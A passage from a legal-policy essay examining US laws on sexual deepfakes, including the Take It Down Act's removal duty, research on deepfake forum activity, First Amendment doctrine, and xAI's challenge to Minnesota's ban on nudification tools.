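Critics mostly fear that platforms will remove lawful images. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an image up after a valid request, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The person who posted the image has no right under the Act to contest the removal. A cautious company will therefore delete when in doubt, and people can exploit that by sending false requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the provision a recipe for "overreach and censorship", and Feiner reports similar warnings from the libertarian Cato Institute and from Public Knowledge. The free speech organisation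 FIRE compares the Act with an earlier federal law against computer-generated child pornography, whose wording could also cover material that only appeared to show it.

These objections are much stronger against the removal duty than against the criminal ban. A prosecutor has to prove every element of the offence in court before anyone goes to prison, while a platform has to act on a notice within 48 hours, without a hearing. Franks and Waldman's comparison with rape law suits the ban well enough, but rape law has nothing like the removal duty.

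### What the authors fear now

Franks is one of the critics. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which she still leads, welcomed the criminal ban but objected that the takedown provision could be misused. Trump had told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, because nobody "gets treated worse than I do online". In comments to Feiner, Franks took this as a sign that the government would use the law "to settle personal scores".

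She finds it suspicious that large platforms supported the Act, and thinks they may expect that it will never be used against them. In her view, the worst outcome would be a law that is a "paper tiger" against the companies that do the most harm but can be used to attack unpopular ones, such as Wikipedia. She also fears that officials could use the Act as a pretext to suppress consensual sexual material, or educational material for children exploring their gender identity or sexual orientation. Even if a court ruled that the law did not cover such material, she says, platforms would already have been discouraged from hosting it.

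This is very close to the worry that the essay dismissed, that even well-intentioned limits on speech "will ultimately harm the most vulnerable". Franks can avoid outright contradiction by replying that she and Waldman defended only well-crafted laws, and that Congress crafted the takedown provision badly. But in 2019 she and Waldman answered the fear of misuse as if good drafting would prevent it, and much of what she told Feiner concerns who enforces the law. Careful drafting offers limited protection against officials who stretch a statute or platforms that comply before a court can rule.

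Waldman had argued along similar lines before the Act existed. In "Disorderly Content" (2022), he wrote that social media platforms disproportionately remove queer and other unconventional sexual expression. He compared this to mid-twentieth-century police campaigns that used vague offences such as disorderly conduct and lewdness against gay people. Because the article criticises private moderation, it supports the essay's point that minorities can be silenced without a government censor. It also gives a reason to worry about the 48-hour duty, because the companies he criticises must carry it out.

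### Has the supply of deepfakes fallen?

Some wrongful removals might be worth accepting if the law sharply reduced abuse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether abuse fell after two events in spring 2025. The House passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider cut it off. They treated the two events as one shock and followed 4chan's board for sexual requests and two large, unnamed pornography forums from November 2024 to September 2025.

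For each section that hosted deepfakes, they estimated what activity would have been without the shock, using a weighted average of other pornography sections on the same site that had closely tracked the deepfake section beforehand. Activity after the shock mostly exceeded the estimate. The deepfake section of the first forum gained about 737 more posts a week than expected, and 111 more newly active contributors. The AI section of the second gained about 103 posts, but its sections for "fakes" and celebrities showed no significant change. The 4chan board gained nearly 3,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for fake sexual images, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

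Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved elsewhere. Displacement probably explains only part of the increase, because MrDeepfakes had collected fewer than 50,000 posts in about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Image generators were also improving during these months, which would raise activity in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography used for comparison. The timing is also imperfect, because activity on the first forum began to climb in mid-March, before the House vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The results are therefore good evidence that the shock did not produce a lasting fall on these sites, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise.

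The researchers stopped collecting data almost eight months before the 48-hour duty began, so they could not test it. But their description of the sites suggests it will have little effect on the first forum or 4chan. The first forum appears to ignore removal requests and has no formal way to make one. On 4chan, posts usually disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. The duty will matter more on mainstream platforms, where a good deal of lawful sexual and queer expression also appears. Victims still have reason to want it there, since their colleagues and readers are more likely to use those platforms than an obscure forum, and Twitter was one of the places where people spread the video of Ayyub.

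## Does the First Amendment permit laws against sexual deepfakes?

Franks and Waldman attack the reasons behind free speech law, but a lower-court judge who found their argument wholly convincing would still have to apply the Supreme Court's tests. Those tests do not depend on the marketplace of ideas alone. Judges also protect speech because they distrust officials who decide what people may say, and because they think adults should judge ideas for themselves. The Supreme Court could abandon its tests, but it has shown little interest in doing so. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the government asked it to deny protection to speech whose social costs outweigh its value, and the Court called that idea "startling and dangerous".

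### What the tests require

A law is content-based if it restricts speech because of its subject or message. Bans on sexual deepfakes are usually content-based, since whether they cover an image depends on what it shows. Courts presume a content-based law unconstitutional unless it passes strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government must prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive law would serve it as well. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on the volume of concerts, faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest.

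Legislators can avoid strict scrutiny by punishing only speech in a category that the First Amendment does not protect. The obvious candidate is obscenity, which is sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But many courts do not consider nudity alone obscene, as Pascale (2023) points out in *Deeply Dehumanizing, Degrading, and Violating*, so obscenity law would miss much of what nudification tools produce.

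Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, goes further, arguing that many AI-generated sexual images are not obscene because people make them to experiment, to joke or to probe the software. This is unpersuasive because, as Mei correctly explains just beforehand, the obscenity test depends on the work, not its maker's intent. One source for the claim is Flynn and colleagues' interviews with perpetrators, some of whom played down their fakes as a joke.

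Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage a person's reputation. It suits deepfakes in one respect, because their makers know they are false, which is usually the hardest thing for a public figure to prove. But it does not cover a fake that no reasonable viewer would take as fact, so Pascale warns that a maker could escape liability by writing "fake" in the title. Fraud law covers lies told to obtain money or something else of value, so it would not cover a sexual fake made for amusement or revenge.

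A statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez*, six justices found it unconstitutional to convict Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, for falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. Four of them thought that the government could punish a lie only if it came with a legally recognised harm or if the law passed a test close to strict scrutiny. Justices Breyer and Kagan applied a milder test, and noted that laws against lying usually require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims. Unlike Alvarez's lie, a sexual deepfake has such a victim.

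Franks and Waldman's argument about counterspeech could also help a state respond to *Alvarez* in court. The four justices thought that public ridicule and an online register of medal winners would protect the medal's honour well enough without a criminal law. A state defending a ban on sexual deepfakes would have to explain why counterspeech is not enough against them. It could answer that nobody can argue with a fake nude, or make the weaker claim that a denial leaves some of the damage in place.

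In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show children having sex, including computer-generated ones, reasoning that making such an image involves no crime and no victim. A separate provision of the same statute covered morphed images, in which someone alters a photograph of a real child to make it sexual. Nobody had challenged that provision, but the Court remarked that these images "implicate the interests of real children". The decision therefore protects sexual images that depict no identifiable person, and leaves open how much protection an image of an identifiable person deserves.

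### The argument from privacy

Franks had already made her constitutional case with Citron in their 2014 article "Criminalizing Revenge Porn", which treated nonconsensual pornography as a breach of privacy. A woman who sends her partner a nude photograph has not agreed to let him publish it, just as a diner who hands a waiter a credit card has not agreed to let him go shopping with it. Citron and Franks argued that the First Amendment gives less protection to speech on purely private matters, because punishing it poses little threat to public debate. They wanted exceptions for images of public interest, but didn't want prosecutors to have to prove that the defendant meant to distress the victim, since many people post these images for money, status or entertainment.

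All fifty states now have laws against nonconsensual pornography, and the state high courts that have ruled on these laws have mostly upheld them, the result Citron and Franks supported. The five leading decisions are *State v. VanBuren*, *People v. Austin*, *State v. Casillas*, *Ex parte Jones* and *State v. Katz*.

| Case | Court | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VanBuren* (2019) | Vermont Supreme Court | Strict scrutiny | Law upheld, charge dismissed |
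| *Austin* (2019) | Illinois Supreme Court | Intermediate scrutiny | Law upheld |
| *Casillas* (2020) | Minnesota Supreme Court | Strict scrutiny | Law upheld |
| *Jones* (2021) | Texas Court of Criminal Appeals | Strict scrutiny | Law upheld on a narrow reading |
| *Katz* (2022) | Indiana Supreme Court | Strict scrutiny | Law upheld |

The Illinois court chose the easier test because it thought the law depended on the lack of consent rather than on what an image showed, and because it considered such images a purely private matter. The first reason is doubtful, because the law applied only to sexual images, and two dissenting judges considered it content-based. In Texas, a lower court had struck down that state's law partly because it might catch people who passed on an image without knowing it was private. The state's highest criminal court interpreted the law as not covering them.

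Four of the five courts upheld a content-based law under the most demanding test. None of the four needed to declare nonconsensual pornography a new category of unprotected speech.

### Can a fake invade someone's privacy?

These rulings concern real images that someone meant to keep private. In the Vermont case, Rebekah VanBuren found and publicly posted nude photographs that another woman had sent to a man on Facebook. The court upheld the law but dismissed the charge because prosecutors had no evidence that the man had given the woman reason to expect confidentiality.

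A deepfake is harder to describe as a breach of confidence, because the maker often starts with a photograph the victim posted publicly, and the naked body is someone else's or computer-generated. Mei concludes that the interest behind the earlier rulings does not extend to fakes. Even Pascale, who wants Congress to criminalize sexual deepfakes, accepts that the privacy concerns are "arguably less severe" because a fake reveals nothing true about a person's intimate life.

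In "Sexual Privacy" (2019), Citron proposed a broader idea of privacy that would cover fakes. She argued that people should control how others see their bodies and sexuality, and that a deepfake takes this control away even though the body it shows is not the victim's. A court could accept this argument, but it could also uphold a deepfake law on narrower grounds. Besides exposure, the state courts were concerned about distress, harassment and lost jobs, all of which a convincing fake can cause.

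The expectation of privacy, which kept the older laws narrow, does not carry over to deepfakes, so a deepfake law needs other limits. It might cover only realistic images of identifiable people, published without consent, and make an exception for matters of public concern. The federal Take It Down Act has limits of this kind.

Pascale would prefer to avoid strict scrutiny by treating sexual deepfakes as unprotected speech. She relies on three federal appeals courts that have denied protection to morphed sexual images of children. In one case, *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a man had pasted girls' faces onto adult women's bodies. No child had taken part in anything sexual, but the court held that the girls risked damage to their reputations and suffered from knowing that someone had exploited their images. Pascale argues that adults suffer in the same way, and that sexual fakes of adults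 have just as little artistic value.

Her comparison of the harms is a good one, but the courts were protecting children, for whom the Supreme Court has long made special rules. *Stevens* is another obstacle because the Court said there that unprotected categories of speech come from history, not from weighing the value of speech against its harm. Pascale asks the Court to set that approach aside for pornography, and admits that persuading it would not be easy.

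The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, instead held in *United States v. Anderson* (2014) that a morphed image of a child was not in an unprotected category of speech. It still upheld the conviction under strict scrutiny. This approach seems more promising for deepfake laws, and four of the five state courts did much the same with real images. It also limits what follows from Mei's argument, because even if sexual deepfakes are protected speech, a state can still punish people for publishing them if its law is narrow enough.

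### Does a sexual deepfake assert anything?

Mei also argues that these images "do not purport to assert" that the person really did what the images show. If that were true, a sexual deepfake would be closer to a drawing than to a lie, and defamation law would not apply to it.

The premise is wrong for a fake that someone passes off as real, because viewers will take it as a record of something the person did. Courts have treated doctored photographs this way. In *Tharpe v. Lawidjaja* (2014), a federal court in Virginia found that photographs altered to make a youth soccer coach look like a porn star were defamatory, partly because they implied that he was unfit to coach children.

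In *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods*, Blitz (2020) argues that a deceptive deepfake deserves even less protection than a spoken lie. Listeners know that a speaker may be lying and can decide whether to trust him, whereas viewers tend to treat a video as evidence that they can check for themselves. He compares deceptive deepfakes to forged medals and fake government websites. On this view, Alvarez's right to tell his story would not have extended to fabricating footage of Ronald Reagan giving him the medal. Because it can be hard to separate deception from art, Blitz would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws against such fakes and require the laws to be viewpoint-neutral.

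This is probably the best constitutional version of Franks and Waldman's complaint about "deliberately deceptive speech". But Blitz thinks the laws most likely to survive are those that require people to disclose that a video is fake. Disclosure is a poor remedy for a sexual deepfake. In an experiment by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace (2021), which Pascale cites, people judged pornographic deepfakes just as harmful and blameworthy when they were labeled as fake.

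Mei's premise is much stronger for labelled fakes, and the precedents favour their makers. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe drunken sex with his mother. No reasonable reader would have believed the advertisement, and the Court refused to let Falwell recover damages for the distress it caused. A state could reply that Falwell was a public figure and the target of satire, unlike a schoolteacher. It would still have to persuade a court that it had a compelling interest other than preventing deception, such as the lack of consent that Benn emphasises.

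FIRE opposes special rules for AI. It holds that the First Amendment covers expression made with AI as it does expression made with older tools, and that governments should rely on existing laws against defamation, fraud, harassment and extortion. This approach is reasonable when someone passes off a fake as real to ruin a person, if the victim can identify the perpetrator. It offers little to the victim of a labelled fake that circulates as entertainment, because the fake may not break any of those laws.

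### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The laws discussed so far mostly punish people who make or share images. In 2026 Minnesota passed a law regulating the companies that supply the software. It forbids them to let anyone use a tool that "nudifies" an identifiable person. Such a tool adds an intimate body part that the original image did not show, and makes it realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the individual pictured. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this. Only one legislator voted against the bill, and the law took effect on 1 August.

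Legislators had heard from three women whose images the same man had used. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he had been a close friend for over 20 years and had made pornographic images of more than 80 other women, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Legislators also heard about an image-editing feature on a large social media site. This was evidently Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X users used it on photographs of real people in December 2025 and January 2026. It produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to an estimate repeated in the attorney general's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

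Gizmodo recalled in *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* that a popular pro-Musk account had said criticising Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". Musk replied that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded such content. Minnesota's law assigns the company the responsibility that both remarks assigned to the user.

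xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes, but argues that the law is content-based and far too broad. The law's list of intimate parts includes the breast, groin and inner thigh, so xAI says that it could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire. One of its examples is a picture of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objects that the law has no exception for people who consent, and that a company can be liable even if it forbids nudification and tries to prevent it.

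Minnesota's lawyers reply that the law regulates a product feature, not speech, so at most intermediate scrutiny applies. They compare nudification software to lock picks and to programs that break the copy protection on DVDs, which courts have allowed governments to restrict. The comparison has some force, but nudification software, unlike a lock pick, produces a picture. Minnesota would let a company offer a tool that adds a coat to a photograph but not one that removes it, and that difference is hard to explain without referring to what the resulting image shows.

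The state's answer on satire is also weak. Its lawyers say the law exempts parody because it covers only realistic images. But the law's test is whether viewers would believe the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene took place. A viewer might know that Pritzker and Christie never wrestled and still assume the bare chests are theirs. The lawyers add that a satirist could make the same picture by hand in Photoshop, but in saying so they concede that the law restricts at least one way of making lawful satire.

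Minnesota's argument is stronger when it explains why it chose to regulate the tool. Laws against publishing images help only after an image exists and someone has found it, and the state cites evidence that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. Its lawyers also claim that the harm occurs "at the moment of nudification", even if the user never shows the image to anyone. This is close to Kirkpatrick's view of the secret deepfake. The five state high court rulings give the claim little support, because they all concern people who disclosed images to others. Minnesota's lawyers cite *Casillas* as if it had made nonconsensual sexual images unprotected speech, but the court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a law against disseminating them.

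The federal Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026), although President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act the year before. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He thought that a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, and found that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The appeals court gave no reasons, so its order is weak evidence of how it will eventually rule. A search in early December found no later decision.

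Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to depend on what an AI company must know before a state can hold it liable. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without knowing what was in it. The Court feared that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected. xAI can argue that a company facing $500,000 penalties would likewise disable lawful features to be safe. Minnesota answers that xAI knows how people misuse Grok, since xAI says it suspended more than 50,000 accounts in 2026.

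Franks and Waldman wrote about criminalising "harmful deep fakes", not about making software companies liable for what their customers create, so their argument does not settle this case. A defeat for Minnesota would not necessarily endanger the laws they had in mind, either. If the Eighth Circuit objects to liability without knowledge, or to a definition that might cover an image of a shirtless governor, a state could still punish a person who knowingly publishes a realistic sexual fake of someone who did not consent.
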